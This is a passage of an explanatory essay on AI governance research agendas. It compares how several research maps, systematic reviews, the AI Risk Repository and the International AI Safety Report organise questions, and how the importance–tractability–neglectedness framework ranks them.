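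The cost of safety shows how the clusters depend on each other. Dafoe laid out a range of views on how much preventing a catastrophe adds to the cost of developing a system: 1 to 10 percent on the most optimistic view, 10 to 100 percent on a middle view, and more than 100 percent on the most pessimistic. If the optimists are right, companies can probably afford to be careful under fairly ordinary rules. But if safety costs as much as the pessimists think, any company that pays for it will fall far behind one that doesn't, and governments may need much more drastic measures. So a political scientist who skips the technical cluster could spend years designing an institution for the wrong case.

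The order of the questions matters for similar reasons. The first question in the technical cluster is whether AI will improve suddenly at nearly everything. Dafoe put it there because, if the answer is yes, much of the effort spent on the next part, about the order in which abilities will arrive, would be wasted. He also thought his questions about domestic politics mattered less if human-level general AI was less than ten years away.

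Reuel and colleagues used two principles at once. One is the *target*, the part of an AI system that somebody wants to govern: data, computing power, models or deployment. The other is the *capacity*, what a regulator or researcher needs to be able to do. Four capacities combine with four targets to give sixteen cells, each with its own open problems. In simplified form, the grid looks like this:

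| | Data | Computing power | Models | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assessment** | Finding illegal or harmful material in huge datasets | Working out which chips matter for AI | Testing what models can do | Measuring effects on users and society |
| **Access** | Letting outsiders study data without exposing private details | Giving academics enough computing power | Letting outsiders study models | Letting researchers see how people use a system |
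| **Verification** | Checking what a developer trained a model on | Checking where chips are and what they ran | Checking claims about a model | Confirming audits and identifying AI-generated content |
| **Security** | Stopping people from extracting training data | Making chips hard to tamper with | Preventing theft of models | Detecting attacks and dangerous uses |

Two more capacities apply to every target. *Operationalization* means turning legal and ethical aims into technical requirements, and *ecosystem monitoring* means keeping track of the industry and its effects.

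A grid makes gaps visible. Someone who has filled in "verification of data" will naturally wonder about verification of computing power, even if few people have written about it. But a problem fits in the grid only if it involves one of the four targets. Reuel and colleagues considered adding companies' internal processes as a target and decided against it, because most of the challenges there are not technical. The grid therefore fits the fatal Uber crash of 2018 badly, since it has no column for the competitive pressure that led engineers to turn off the emergency brake.

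Barnett and Scher divided their questions by what governments might do about advanced AI. In *Off Switch and Halt*, countries build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI projects everywhere, and eventually do stop them, perhaps for decades. In the *US National Project*, the American government races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI development worldwide. *Light-Touch* is roughly the situation in 2025, with private companies in charge and little regulation. In *Threat of Sabotage*, AI progress is slow because the great powers threaten to wreck each other's projects. Another chapter lists questions about understanding the world that are useful in many scenarios.

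This division clearly shows which questions are worth answering whatever happens. One of the map's tables matches the most important questions to scenarios, and trends in the computing power that frontier AI requires matter in every scenario. The division also prompts questions about moving from one future to another, such as how a national project could recognise that it had become too dangerous and change course. But a future that isn't on the list, such as a Chinese national project, gets no questions of its own. Barnett and Scher also mostly put off the question of how to resume AI development after a halt, for instance through a single international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre.

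They favour the first scenario, Off Switch and Halt, and call the other three "reckless and dangerous". They rate each scenario on four risks, and give Off Switch and Halt "low" on three and "mid" on authoritarian lock-in. But they list the difficulty of getting countries to agree separately, among the scenario's disadvantages. The ratings therefore seem to describe a successful halt, and a failed attempt could be considerably more dangerous.

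Even so, the map is useful to people who disagree with its conclusion. The chapter on the US National Project is about 15 pages long, compared with 16 for Off Switch and Halt, because Barnett and Scher also wanted to make the most likely futures less dangerous. This leads them to include, among their most important questions, how a US National Project could gain a decisive advantage over every other country. The choice is awkward because a good answer might help Americans see the dangers of the plan but would also help them carry it out.

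Ziosi and colleagues took their headings from ISO 31000, an international risk management standard that long predates frontier AI. Suppose a company worries that its new model could help criminals break into hospital computers. In *risk planning*, the company decides what the model is for and how much risk it will accept. In *risk identification*, it works out how criminals might use the model and what could follow. It then estimates how likely and how severe the harm is (*risk analysis*), compares that estimate with the limit it set at the start (*risk evaluation*), and reduces the risk until it is acceptable (*risk mitigation*).

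Following these steps reveals practical problems that a political scientist could easily miss. For example, a company is supposed to plan for foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, but Ziosi and colleagues found that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. But because the map follows these steps, it mainly takes the point of view of an organisation that already develops or uses AI. Regulators and outside auditors appear where they affect that organisation's process. The map leaves out questions that a company's risk department can't answer, such as whether two countries should be racing each other.

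### Where the questions come from

Dafoe wrote most of his agenda himself, with comments and some longer contributions from dozens of people. The first draft dates from July 2017. Barnett and Scher based their scenarios partly on other people's scenarios. They often found these vague and warned that they might have misrepresented some of them. They also said that many of their research questions are still one or two steps away from being well-defined projects.

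The other two maps were built more formally. Reuel and colleagues first searched two academic databases for papers whose titles or abstracts combined "technical" with terms for AI and governance, and found none. They broadened the search, drafted a list of capacities and asked five experts to criticize it. This first version of the map was only a list, and the targets were added as a result of the experts' discussion. More than 30 researchers and practitioners then took part in further rounds of interviews and focus groups.

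As a last check, Reuel and colleagues compared their grid with earlier classifications, including Dafoe's. They reported that it had a place for every major challenge in those classifications that could have a technical component. They also decided which challenges could have one, which weakens the check. They acknowledged that a taxonomy can't be tested against a ground truth, and that theirs reflects the experience of the experts who made it. They wrote that no single taxonomy of AI governance is the correct one, and that a good one reveals new insights or gaps.

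Ziosi and colleagues drew their open problems from a review of the literature on each stage of risk management. This makes their choices easier to trace than Dafoe's, but a map made this way misses whatever the literature misses. They warned that a stage may have few open problems listed because nobody understands it well enough to describe them, so a short list doesn't necessarily mean the stage is in good shape.

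### Priorities and pointers

Maps differ in how much advice they include about which questions to work on. Dafoe deliberately gave no strong advice beyond some general criteria for choosing. He thought the community had a vast range of work to do and that people should specialise in what they were good at.

Barnett and Scher put a star beside questions they considered especially important. The starred questions and their sub-questions make up about 40 percent of all the projects, so the stars narrow the choice only somewhat. Their other labels may be more useful to someone choosing a topic. One marks projects that people inside the US government are best placed to do, so a student who wants to study diplomatic back-channels can see that officials already know more about them. Another marks projects for AI developers, and a third marks work that may only become possible later.

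Reuel and colleagues included a guide that sorts their problems by the reader's background, so cryptographers, for example, can look up which problems need cryptography. Although the problems are not ranked, the guide still steers people towards work that suits their existing skills.

Ziosi and colleagues labelled each problem as one of three types: scientists disagree about the facts or methods, AI companies' practices conflict with established risk management, or everyone agrees on what to do but organisations don't do it. The labels help in choosing a remedy. Disagreement among scientists calls for more research, but more research will probably do little to change a company that ignores accepted practice. Ziosi and colleagues also named who is best placed to act, such as developers, regulators or standards bodies.

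These documents devote a lot of space to existing work. Dafoe told readers who wanted more detail to follow his references. Reuel and colleagues cite earlier attempts under almost every problem and often explain why they fell short. This can save a newcomer months. For example, someone who wants to prove which data a developer used to train a model learns immediately that a protocol exists, that adding small amounts of harmful data can defeat it, and that it requires the developer to hand over confidential information.

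### One question on four maps

If a government promises not to train AI systems above a certain size, how could an outsider verify what the chips in one of its data centres were used for?

Dafoe's map puts the question of inspecting data centres under AI politics, among ways to avoid an international race. Dafoe described four institutions of increasing strength. The first sets safety standards. The second also checks whether countries comply and authorises sanctions, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. The third can enforce the rules itself, and the fourth controls the dangerous technology directly. Inspecting a data centre would take at least the second, and Dafoe's main concern was whether great powers would ever give an inspectorate enough power. He put the engineering in another cluster, where he asked whether cryptography could let countries monitor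 an agreement without revealing their secrets.

On the grid, the question has a cell almost to itself, where verification meets computing power. Reuel and colleagues broke it down into methods that engineers can work on:

- **Reading the chip's own record.** Some chips contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area that can vouch for the program it ran. It could also produce a hash, a short code calculated from the inputs and outputs. The owner could later prove what the chip did by reproducing the code, without publishing the data. The necessary low-level software does not exist for current hardware, and the method may be too slow for the largest clusters.
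- **Checking a training diary.** The developer saves hashed snapshots of a model during training, along with a record of each step. A cluster of computers that both sides trust then checks that those steps would really have produced that model. Training involves randomness, which makes an exact check difficult, and somebody has to build a cluster that both sides trust.
- **Watching from outside.** Companies that rent out computing power already collect general data on their customers' activity. Patterns in how hard the processors work might distinguish AI training from other jobs. A customer who wants to cheat could add noise to the pattern or split the work among several providers.

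They also noted that the same tools could let a government monitor everyone who uses advanced chips. One possible safeguard is to let chip owners volunteer proof instead of giving a regulator remote control of the chips.

Barnett and Scher ask how governments can monitor the computing power they know about, mainly to make sure nobody uses it to break a halt. They star the question, and their table marks it as also relevant to the US National Project and Threat of Sabotage, but not to Light-Touch. Leaving out Light-Touch looks like a mistake. Reuel and colleagues give several everyday uses for verification, such as a cloud company showing that its chips did not train an unreported model, or the owner of a supercomputer showing that it ran climate simulations. Both could come up under very light regulation.

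The question has no obvious place on the map by Ziosi and colleagues. The closest fit is risk analysis, under gathering external information, but the map mainly covers the developer's work, and the question comes from an inspector who doubts what a developer has reported. It would fit more naturally under "monitoring and review" or "recording and reporting". Ziosi and colleagues left out these two standard parts of risk management to keep the project manageable, and may add them later.

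Someone using only Dafoe's map would probably write about treaties, while someone using only the grid would probably write about chips. A treaty negotiator needs to know that the best current methods are unproven. An engineer needs to know whether the countries involved would accept a trusted cluster, because if they won't, the training diary is useless even if it works.

### Questions with a place on only one map

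If AI puts many people out of work, governments will need money to support and retrain them. AI companies might then move to whichever country taxes them least, and countries could compete to offer the lowest rate. Dafoe asked whether this competition was likely and whether a global tax system could prevent it. The question belongs to AI politics, and he included it because inequality can affect what kind of government a country has.

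None of the three newer maps has a place for this question. It isn't technical, and Reuel and colleagues acknowledged that their grid leaves out effects on jobs. It also isn't one of the four catastrophes Barnett and Scher want to prevent, and no company would find it by working through its own risk management. Many voters would probably consider it one of the most important questions about AI, so a researcher who relied on these maps would have a somewhat skewed view of the subject.

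A map can also include a question that has no natural place in the others. Reuel and colleagues ask how to share public computing power fairly among academics, which fits neatly into the cell for access to computing power. In both examples, the scope rules explain much of what is left out. But the grid also helps explain why the question about sharing computing power appears at all, because anyone filling in that cell has to think about who gets to use the chips.

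### How maps age

Dafoe introduced the governance problem with a scenario set one year ahead. A leading AI lab concludes that, with a big push, it could probably develop superhuman abilities in strategically important areas within 6 to 24 months. The possible areas include lie detection, cyber operations, persuasion, science and perhaps AI research itself. Nobody knows which abilities will come first, how to build them safely or how to release them in a way that benefits everyone. Dafoe defined the field's task as preparing for this scenario and for the other high-stakes effects of advanced AI.

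By May 2025 the first part no longer looked very hypothetical. That month, Barnett and Scher wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were explicitly trying to build systems that exceed human performance at most cognitive tasks, and that many experts expected them to succeed within a few years. They also wrote that the world did not appear prepared, so in their view the task Dafoe had set the field was far from finished.

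The match isn't exact. Barnett and Scher thought that AI smarter than the smartest humans might arrive in the 2020s or the 2030s, a much wider range than the 6 to 24 months in Dafoe's scenario. They also give more prominence to AI research, the tentative last item on Dafoe's list, and describe automating it as one possible path to superintelligence. In Dafoe's scenario the lab sees the change coming, which leaves open how anyone else would find out. Barnett and Scher address this by asking what kinds of transparency governments should have into private AI development.

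A second question was whether governments would come to treat AI research as a national security matter, and what legal tools they would use to control it. Dafoe wrote when basic AI research was mostly open, and he mentioned computing power only in brackets, as an example of something a state might restrict. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of a broad range of advanced chips to China. Nvidia sold a chip called the A800 that met the limits until the government tightened the rules a year later. Reuel and colleagues note that the A800 could still handle complex AI work. They also describe smuggling chips as straightforward, so researchers who once asked whether national security would affect AI now ask how to find a chip after export.

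The same events weakened one of Dafoe's reasons for optimism. He had thought an agreement on AI might be easier to reach than some earlier arms control agreements because relations between China and the West were fairly cooperative by comparison. That premise is worth checking before using that part of the agenda today.

Dafoe also asked how AI performance depends on computing power, data and training time. He cited an estimate that the computing power behind leading AI systems had been doubling every three and a half months. The success of scaling answered the question well enough for governments to act, and in 2023 a US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Barnett and Scher now ask how the computing requirements are changing, because better algorithms could let developers build dangerous systems with fewer chips. A fixed threshold would then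 miss some of these systems.

Newer maps also go out of date. Reuel and colleagues cited the 2023 executive order as a reason for research on reporting and verifying training runs. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, about six months after their map first appeared. Their technical questions remained relevant because an international agreement would need the same tools, but a researcher who wanted to help enforce the order no longer had a reason for the project.

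Questions about values have changed much less. Dafoe asked how to mediate between groups that want different things from AI, and that question remains open despite new chips and laws. He considered ideal governance the least developed part of both his agenda and the field, so it also had less content that could go out of date.

Regular updates help with some of this. Dafoe gave his agenda a version number and planned to revise it, and Ziosi and colleagues have an online repository alongside their paper. But the questions are easier to update than the headings. Adding Barnett and Scher's question about transparency to Dafoe's agenda would take one line, but somebody would first have to decide whether it belongs to the technical landscape or to politics.

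## How a research map differs from a literature review

Research maps cite a lot of existing work, and literature reviews often end with suggestions for future research, so people can easily mistake one for the other. The contrast is sharpest between a map and a systematic review, the strictest kind of literature review, in which reviewers find and select studies by rules they set in advance. Six tests separate them:

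| Test | Research map | Systematic review |
|---|---|---|
| What is each entry? | A question | A study |
| How does an entry get in? | The author thinks somebody should answer it | It turns up in the search and meets the rules |
| What does an empty category mean? | The author had no questions to put there | The reviewers found no studies that met their rules |
| May the author rank the entries? | Yes, by importance | Usually only by the quality of the evidence |
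| Could another team get the same result? | Probably not | Mostly, if the reviewers describe their method fully |
| What would show it to be wrong? | A question that rests on a mistake or that somebody has already answered | A study that the reviewers wrongly left out or misread |

Many literature reviews are looser than this. In a narrative review, an expert chooses the studies that seem most relevant, and another expert might choose quite different ones.

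Anyone who doubts a systematic review can repeat the search and look for papers the reviewers should have included. A research map is harder to prove wrong. If someone complained that the three newer maps leave out tax competition, their makers could fairly reply that it was out of scope. Critics can still show that a question on a map is confused, or that no possible answer would change what anyone does.

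### Specified ignorance

Robert Merton, an American sociologist of science, used the term "specified ignorance" for a clear statement of something that nobody yet knows but that people need to know in order to learn more. Nobody knows how many emails the world's AI regulators sent on a given day, but that isn't specified ignorance, because no other research depends on the answer. "We need to know more about verification" is about something important, but it is too vague for a researcher to know what to find out.

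Reuel and colleagues were much more specific about checking a developer's training records, and they described a problem a researcher could start on right away. Because training involves randomness, an inspector needs a way to tell mismatches in an honest developer's records from cheating.

A good research map requires some literature review, because it takes a lot of knowledge to say precisely what is unknown. Reuel and colleagues could describe the problem because they had read the existing proposals and seen where they fell short. Many of Barnett and Scher's questions, by contrast, point to gaps without fully specifying them.

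A research map can include questions that nobody has studied. In 2018, Dafoe could ask whether cryptography would let countries monitor an AI agreement without revealing their secrets, even if nobody had tried it. A systematic review can include an idea like this only after somebody has written a paper about it.

### How a systematic review works

Ideally, reviewers begin with a question and a written plan, called a protocol, so that they can't quietly change the rules once they see which studies they like. They search several databases with fixed terms, discard irrelevant papers by title and abstract, and read the rest in full. They collect the same information from every remaining paper and look for patterns. Many follow PRISMA, a checklist of what a review should report, such as how many papers the reviewers discarded at each stage and why.

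Batool, Zowghi and Bano (2024), in *Responsible AI Governance*, used a method of this kind from software engineering. They asked which frameworks, models, tools and policies researchers had proposed for governing AI, for which industries, and with what limitations. They searched Google Scholar and four other services for English-language papers from 2013 to 2023 that contained "governance" and either "AI" or "artificial intelligence". They excluded reports, book chapters, and papers on unrelated subjects such as environmental governance.

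Screening left 2,918 papers, and later steps reduced these to 225 and then 61. Batool and colleagues attributed the last reduction to "snowballing", which means checking the papers that a study cites and the papers that cite it. But snowballing normally adds papers, so it doesn't explain why the number fell.

Batool and colleagues followed a method designed mainly for studies that collect new data. They found so few of these on AI governance that they also accepted discussion papers and earlier reviews, which made up 42 of the 61 papers they included. They then checked whether each paper explained who should govern AI, what they should govern, when in a system's development, and how.

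Only five papers answered all four questions. Twenty concentrated on how to govern AI and neglected matters such as who should do it and when. Eleven papers covered the governance of data and nine covered the governance of AI systems, but only one covered the process of developing AI. None covered the people who build the systems, such as developers and designers. Of the solutions that Batool and colleagues sorted by level, 19 were for single organisations, eight were national and two were international.

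These findings are useful to someone who is about to propose another framework. A company that adopts principles without deciding who enforces them, or when, may find that nobody does. The exact numbers are less reliable, because coding a paper takes judgement. One of the five "complete" papers named only "multiple parties" as those who should govern, so a stricter reader would have counted four.

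In a later version of the review, Batool, Zowghi and Bano also changed the set of papers, asking the same four questions of 28 articles instead of 61. Another team could easily arrive at a third number. The general pattern may well survive such changes, but "five out of 61" describes one selection of papers rather than the whole field.

### What the search could not find

Some of the gaps in the review come from its inclusion rules. They would have excluded both of Dafoe's overviews of the field, since the 2018 agenda was a report and the 2022 one was a book chapter. The rules probably affected some subjects more than others. People who study treaties and arms control often publish in books and think-tank reports, so the two international solutions in the review don't show that hardly anyone has worked on international governance. Batool and colleagues planned to cover reports and company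 documents in later work.

The search terms matter too. A paper about "regulating" or "overseeing" AI could be highly relevant and never use the word "governance".

*The Moral Check* (2026), a systematic review of AI governance, has stricter rules. It excludes purely theoretical opinion pieces, along with speculative essays that make no comparisons and lack an empirical or technical framework. These rules would exclude Flynn's post on disentanglement research. Without such rules, a review could fill up with manifestos and neglect evidence about what works. But the rules also remove many of the texts in which people first propose a new question.

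Reviews of reviews inherit these exclusions. *Toward Effective AI Governance* (Ribeiro, Rocha and colleagues, 2025) examined nine reviews published by two engineering and computing societies and found that few described governance mechanisms in enough detail to act on. That is a fair criticism of the nine reviews, but it doesn't show that nobody had designed such mechanisms. Reuel and colleagues had discussed many technical ones the year before.

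Other gaps exist because the research had barely begun. AI agents are systems that take actions, such as making purchases, with limited human supervision. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) found no earlier literature review on how to govern them, and lists the 2025 version of the review by Batool and colleagues among the general reviews that don't cover the subject. If a company's purchasing agent made a bad deal with a supplier's agent and the company wanted to know who should have been supervising, the literature up to 2023 would have been little help, simply because the problem was new.

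Reviewers can find that a topic is missing from the literature only if somebody has already thought of it. Even the most striking gap in the review, the lack of any paper on governing developers, showed up only because of the choice of headings. Batool and colleagues listed "humans" among the things to govern because they took the category from earlier work that Zowghi had co-written. If they had drawn their headings from the 61 papers alone, there would have been no empty category to notice.

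### Maas's review and its blanks

Maas called *Advanced AI Governance* a literature review, and it mostly lists existing work. The first part covers *problem-clarifying* research, such as estimates of when advanced AI might arrive. The second covers *option-identifying* research on who could influence AI and how, for example through the supply of chips. The third covers *prescriptive* work, which sets priorities or makes concrete proposals, such as a licensing system for AI developers.

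Maas included anything that helps answer "a part of the advanced AI governance puzzle", such as forum posts and historical studies of other technologies by people who weren't thinking about AI. This loose rule suits a young field whose useful ideas are scattered across many disciplines, but another researcher applying it would end up with a different list.

The review is most like a research map where it lists topics without sources. Maas included these topics deliberately, explaining that a missing reference meant either not having found much work on the topic or having missed it. For example, the list of possible routes to advanced AI includes merging human and digital cognition without a source. Brain–computer interfaces are a well-established research subject, so the missing source may reflect the limits of the search more than a lack of relevant work.

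Maas estimated that the review captured "at best ~70%" of the research on many of its topics, and probably less. That is a guess, since nobody had counted the whole literature, but it helps in interpreting topics where the review lists no research. If Maas had a 70 percent chance of finding each paper, independently of the others, a topic with one paper would have a 30 percent chance of looking empty. The chance would fall to 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3) with two papers and about 3 percent with three.

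Assuming that a reviewer misses each paper independently is optimistic, because papers on one topic may all use another discipline's vocabulary, and someone who misses one will then miss the rest. The papers may also be unpublished, and Maas mostly left out unpublished work while acknowledging that it makes up a significant share of the field's important work. A gap in the review is therefore a good reason to search further before concluding that nobody has studied the topic.

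Maas also reported more organised work on describing the problem of advanced AI than on drafting concrete proposals. That difference would be hard to see in a research map, which can list fifty questions under each of two headings even if one has a large literature and the other has almost none.

### Evidence gap maps and the AI Risk Repository

Researchers in international development use evidence gap maps to show where studies are missing. A typical map is a grid with interventions, such as cash payments to poor families, down the side and outcomes, such as school attendance, along the top. Each cell shows the studies that measured one intervention's effect on one outcome. An empty cell means the search found no such studies, and a crowded cell may mean there are enough to review together.

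The grid by Reuel and colleagues looks like an evidence gap map, but its cells contain open problems. Despite its name, an evidence gap map is closer to a systematic review on most of the six tests, because its entries are studies selected by fixed rules. It also doesn't show whether an empty cell marks a neglected question or one that probably isn't worth studying, such as the effect of school uniforms on crop yields.

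An evidence gap map of AI governance might have rows for audits, licences and incident reporting, and columns for fewer accidents and faster detection of problems. Most cells would probably be empty for now, because few of the papers that Batool and colleagues found had collected any data.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) is a related project, a database of risks drawn from other people's lists and taxonomies. By March 2026 it contained 1,725 risks from 74 documents. It receives regular updates, and the one in December 2025 added nine documents and about 200 risks (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025).

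Slattery and colleagues registered their protocol in advance. Their searches produced 17,288 records, and they used software that learned from their decisions to choose which to read next. Two people screened 7,945 records before stopping. To check the software, they had picked four key papers it should find. The first model found three but ranked the fourth several thousand records further down. A second model put the missing paper among its first two suggestions. Without the check, even a careful search could have missed an important paper and nobody would have known.

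The search and early expert suggestions supplied 43 of the 74 documents. The other 31 came from 122 later recommendations, so the collection now depends partly on who recommends documents.

Slattery and colleagues sorted the risks under the headings of an existing taxonomy, changed the headings when some risks didn't fit, and repeated this until every relevant risk had a place. They started with six areas of risk from language models and ended with seven domains and 24 subdomains, partly because many risks concerning the safety and failures of AI systems didn't fit any of the original six. These headings are based more on the literature than Dafoe's were, but this method can only sort risks that earlier lists mentioned.

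The average document covered only eight of the 24 subdomains. Risks from several AI systems interacting appeared in 7 percent of documents, and the welfare and rights of AI systems in 3 percent. Slattery and colleagues suggested giving both more attention in future taxonomies.

Those percentages measure how often broad lists of AI risks include each category, not how much research exists on it. Slattery and colleagues excluded any document that dealt with only one category of risk, a rule they added after registering the protocol. A hundred papers devoted entirely to AI welfare would therefore not have raised its figure of 3 percent.

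The database doesn't rank the risks or record how likely or severe they are. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs it, publishes a separate survey of experts' views on which risks matter most. This is sensible because someone who distrusts the experts can still use the database. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes how the initiative also works with CSET to apply its categories to more than 1,000 governance documents.

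One person coded each risk, discussing it with the team when necessary. Nobody has formally tested whether outsiders would sort the risks the same way.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. This led to the *International AI Safety Report* series, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. More than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, guided the second report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

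The report summarises evidence and makes no specific policy recommendations, which probably makes it easier for people who disagree about policy to work on it together. Kapoor was one of the writers and Narayanan was a senior adviser, although their view of AI as a normal technology is far from the consensus among people who worry about losing control of AI.

But a report that makes no recommendations still involves choices about what matters. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The 2026 edition left them out to concentrate on "emerging risks", meaning risks from the most capable AI systems. Bengio and colleagues explained that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that other bodies, such as a United Nations scientific panel, cover the broader effects. Both reasons are reasonable, but a minister who read only the 2026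 edition might conclude that biased software had become less of a problem since 2025, when the report's scope had changed.

The main headings are malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (those that come from the widespread use of AI across society). They closely resemble the three lenses of misuse, accident and structure, but here they serve as categories.

The report is hard to classify by repeatability. Bengio and colleagues describe how outside specialists, government nominees, companies and civil society groups reviewed their drafts. This should catch many errors, but it isn't a search that another team could repeat. The report also contains forecasts and scenarios of progress up to 2030, which a search of past studies could not have produced alone.

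Each section lists gaps in the evidence to guide future research, and some come close to specified ignorance. On biological weapons, for example, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI systems can give expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. It remained difficult to assess how far practical barriers, such as obtaining the materials, would stop people who had the instructions. A researcher can see from this gap what to study and why it matters, and it can be stated so precisely because of the knowledge gathered in the review.

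### Mistaking one for the other

Questions and studies are separate kinds of entry, but a document can mix them in any proportion. Barnett and Scher list mostly questions, while Batool and colleagues cover mostly studies. Zuiderwijk, Chen and Salem, in *Implications of the use of artificial intelligence in public governance*, systematically reviewed 26 articles and then proposed a research agenda based partly on what they had found. Maas combined questions and studies in a single list. It is safer to apply the six tests to the passage someone wants to rely on than to trust the word "review" or "agenda" in the title.

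Someone who takes a map for a review may treat its questions as findings. An official could cite Barnett and Scher's chapter on Threat of Sabotage as evidence that sabotage is likely, although it mainly lists open questions. A student using an old map could make the opposite mistake and assume that its questions are still unanswered. Dafoe's 2018 question about how AI performance depends on computing power now has a large literature, and a few hours of searching would keep the student from repeating some of that work.

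People who mistake a literature review for a research map treat the number of papers on a topic as a sign of its priority. Batool and colleagues found ten papers with governance proposals for healthcare and three for robotics. One funder might conclude that healthcare is more important because more researchers have chosen it. Another might decide that robotics is neglected and fund it instead. Either mistake could spread, since reviews can influence what a field studies next. Neither funder could learn from the review how much harm badly governed robots or medical software might do, or whether another paper would help prevent it.

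## Ranking questions for one researcher and for a whole field

A funder choosing between robotics and healthcare has to consider how much each problem matters, how easily researchers could make progress on it, and how many already work on it. The best-known way of combining these three factors comes from philanthropy, where people wanted to know what one more dollar would achieve. A researcher choosing a topic faces much the same question, but a whole field faces a different one because its members may all follow the same advice at once.

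### The formula and an invented example

Holden Karnofsky developed the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework in about 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy. Owen Cotton-Barratt turned it into a formula in late 2014. In the version that EA Forum's *ITN framework* sets out, each factor is a ratio:

- **Importance** = good done / percentage of the problem solved
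- **Tractability** = percentage of the problem solved / percentage increase in resources
- **Neglectedness** = percentage increase in resources / extra person or dollar

Multiplying the three ratios cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra person or dollar.

Two of the questions on the maps are how to verify what a data centre's chips have been doing and how to stop countries from competing to offer AI companies the lowest taxes. All the figures in this table are invented, and the units of good are arbitrary.

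| Invented figures | Verifying chip use | Tax competition |
|---|---|---|
| Good done by solving 1% of the problem | 10 units | 3 units |
| Share solved by a 1% increase in resources | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Researchers already at work | 50 | 5 |
| Increase in resources from one extra researcher | 2% | 20% |
| **Good done by one extra researcher** | 10 × 0.2 × 2 = **4 units** | 3 × 0.3 × 20 = **18 units** |

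On these figures, one extra researcher does four and a half times as much good on tax competition as on verification, even though verification is more than three times as important. Most of the difference comes from how many people already work on each question, since a newcomer adds a fifth to the work on tax but only a fiftieth to the work on verification.

The advantage of working on tax over verification shrinks as more people join. Suppose 18 newcomers join the five people working on tax. The next one would increase the work by only 4.3 percent and do 3.9 units of good, slightly less than the 4 units available in verification. This calculation assumes fixed tractability, meaning that each 1 percent increase in resources produces the same amount of progress however many people already work on the problem. Returns then diminish logarithmically. *A framework for comparing global problems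 in terms of expected impact*, an 80,000 Hours guide for people choosing careers, treats this pattern as the most likely.

Some problems have increasing returns. A treaty might need a lawyer, an engineer and a diplomat before any of them can make much progress, so the third recruit could be worth more than the first. According to the EA Forum, William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have proposed replacing neglectedness with "leverage", a factor that describes how existing work affects the value of additional work. Leverage also covers problems where returns stay constant or increase.

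### How large a difference has to be

80,000 Hours converts each factor into a score on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much. People can then add the scores instead of multiplying the ratios. In the invented example, tax competition's 4.5-fold advantage over verification comes to about 1.3 points.

Staff at 80,000 Hours are reasonably confident in a ranking when two problems' scores differ by four points or more, a factor of 100. They consider a gap of three points or less, a factor of about 32 at most, closer to a toss-up. They built the method to compare whole problems such as global health, which receives about $300 billion a year, and factory farming, which receives under $100 million. Those two differ in neglectedness alone by a factor of more than a thousand. Two questions from the same research map will seldom be so far apart, particularly if the mapmaker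 has already left out the unimportant ones. The method is probably more useful for deciding whether to work on AI governance at all than for choosing between neighbouring questions within it.

How broadly a question is worded can also change its score. Malaria looks more pressing than global health as a whole because it is an especially promising part of it. Similarly, a well-chosen protocol for checking training records could outscore the broader heading "verification". Someone could keep narrowing a favourite question until it ranked first. Researchers can also easily mismatch the factors by accident, for example by dividing the importance of all chip verification by the small number of people who work on one protocol.

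Neglectedness is the easiest factor to misread. Ageing accounts for almost two thirds of ill health worldwide, yet very few institutes study how to prevent its causes, partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard. Neglect can therefore be a sign of low tractability as well as an opportunity. People who use the factors informally may also count neglect twice, by calling a question important because nobody is working on it and then giving it more credit for being neglected. Writing out the ratios makes double counting harder, because each ratio has its own units.

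### Dafoe's criteria for choosing

Dafoe used an informal version in the 2018 agenda. He advised researchers to choose questions that seemed important, tractable and neglected, in which they had a comparative advantage, and which interested them. He gave signs to look for instead of numbers:

- A question is more likely to be important if it could uncover a consideration that changes the whole picture, or if it bears directly on an urgent policy decision.
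- It is more likely to be tractable if the researcher can describe a well-defined strategy for answering it, if it can stand alone, or if it reduces to questions of fact.
- It is more likely to be neglected if the answer would not mainly add to somebody's profit or power, and if it falls outside the traditional research communities.

These signs often conflict. A question that falls outside every discipline will usually lack an established method, so what makes it neglected can also make it less tractable. Flynn's questions about arms races and openness, none of which could be studied on its own, were an extreme case.

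Dafoe's simplest rule of thumb was to begin with whatever questions "most grab you" and "start furiously working". This rule has some quantitative support. 80,000 Hours estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median. If a good match between person and question accounts for even a modest part of that gap, it could easily outweigh a 4.5-fold difference between two questions. A tax lawyer with no interest in cryptography shouldn't move to chip verification just because it scores slightly higher.

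Personal fit also helps explain why the agenda does not rank questions for the whole community. Dafoe wrote that he could tell any person what to prioritise, but a single ranking could not account for differences between readers.

### How much of the value is in the answer

The formula assumes that the point of research is to solve the problem. Dafoe later called this the *product model* and thought it suited work such as developing a COVID-19 vaccine, where everyone can see in advance what the product is for. For AI governance he preferred a *field-building model*, in which research is also valuable because it trains people, brings in experts from other disciplines, gives thoughtful researchers the standing to advise governments, and helps organisations find and place promising juniors. In 2020 he estimated that perhaps 80 percent of the value of AI governance research came from these other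 benefits.

He reasoned that nobody can predict the details of the decisions that will matter. He expected any blueprint for the international control of AI written many years in advance to fail, but he thought the people who had tried to write one would understand the problem much better when a real negotiation began. He compared this with the attempts to control nuclear weapons in 1945 and 1946, which depended on misunderstandings with the Soviet Union, on American public opinion and on the personalities of a few officials. No earlier paper could have covered all of that, but experts who were ready to adapt could have helped.

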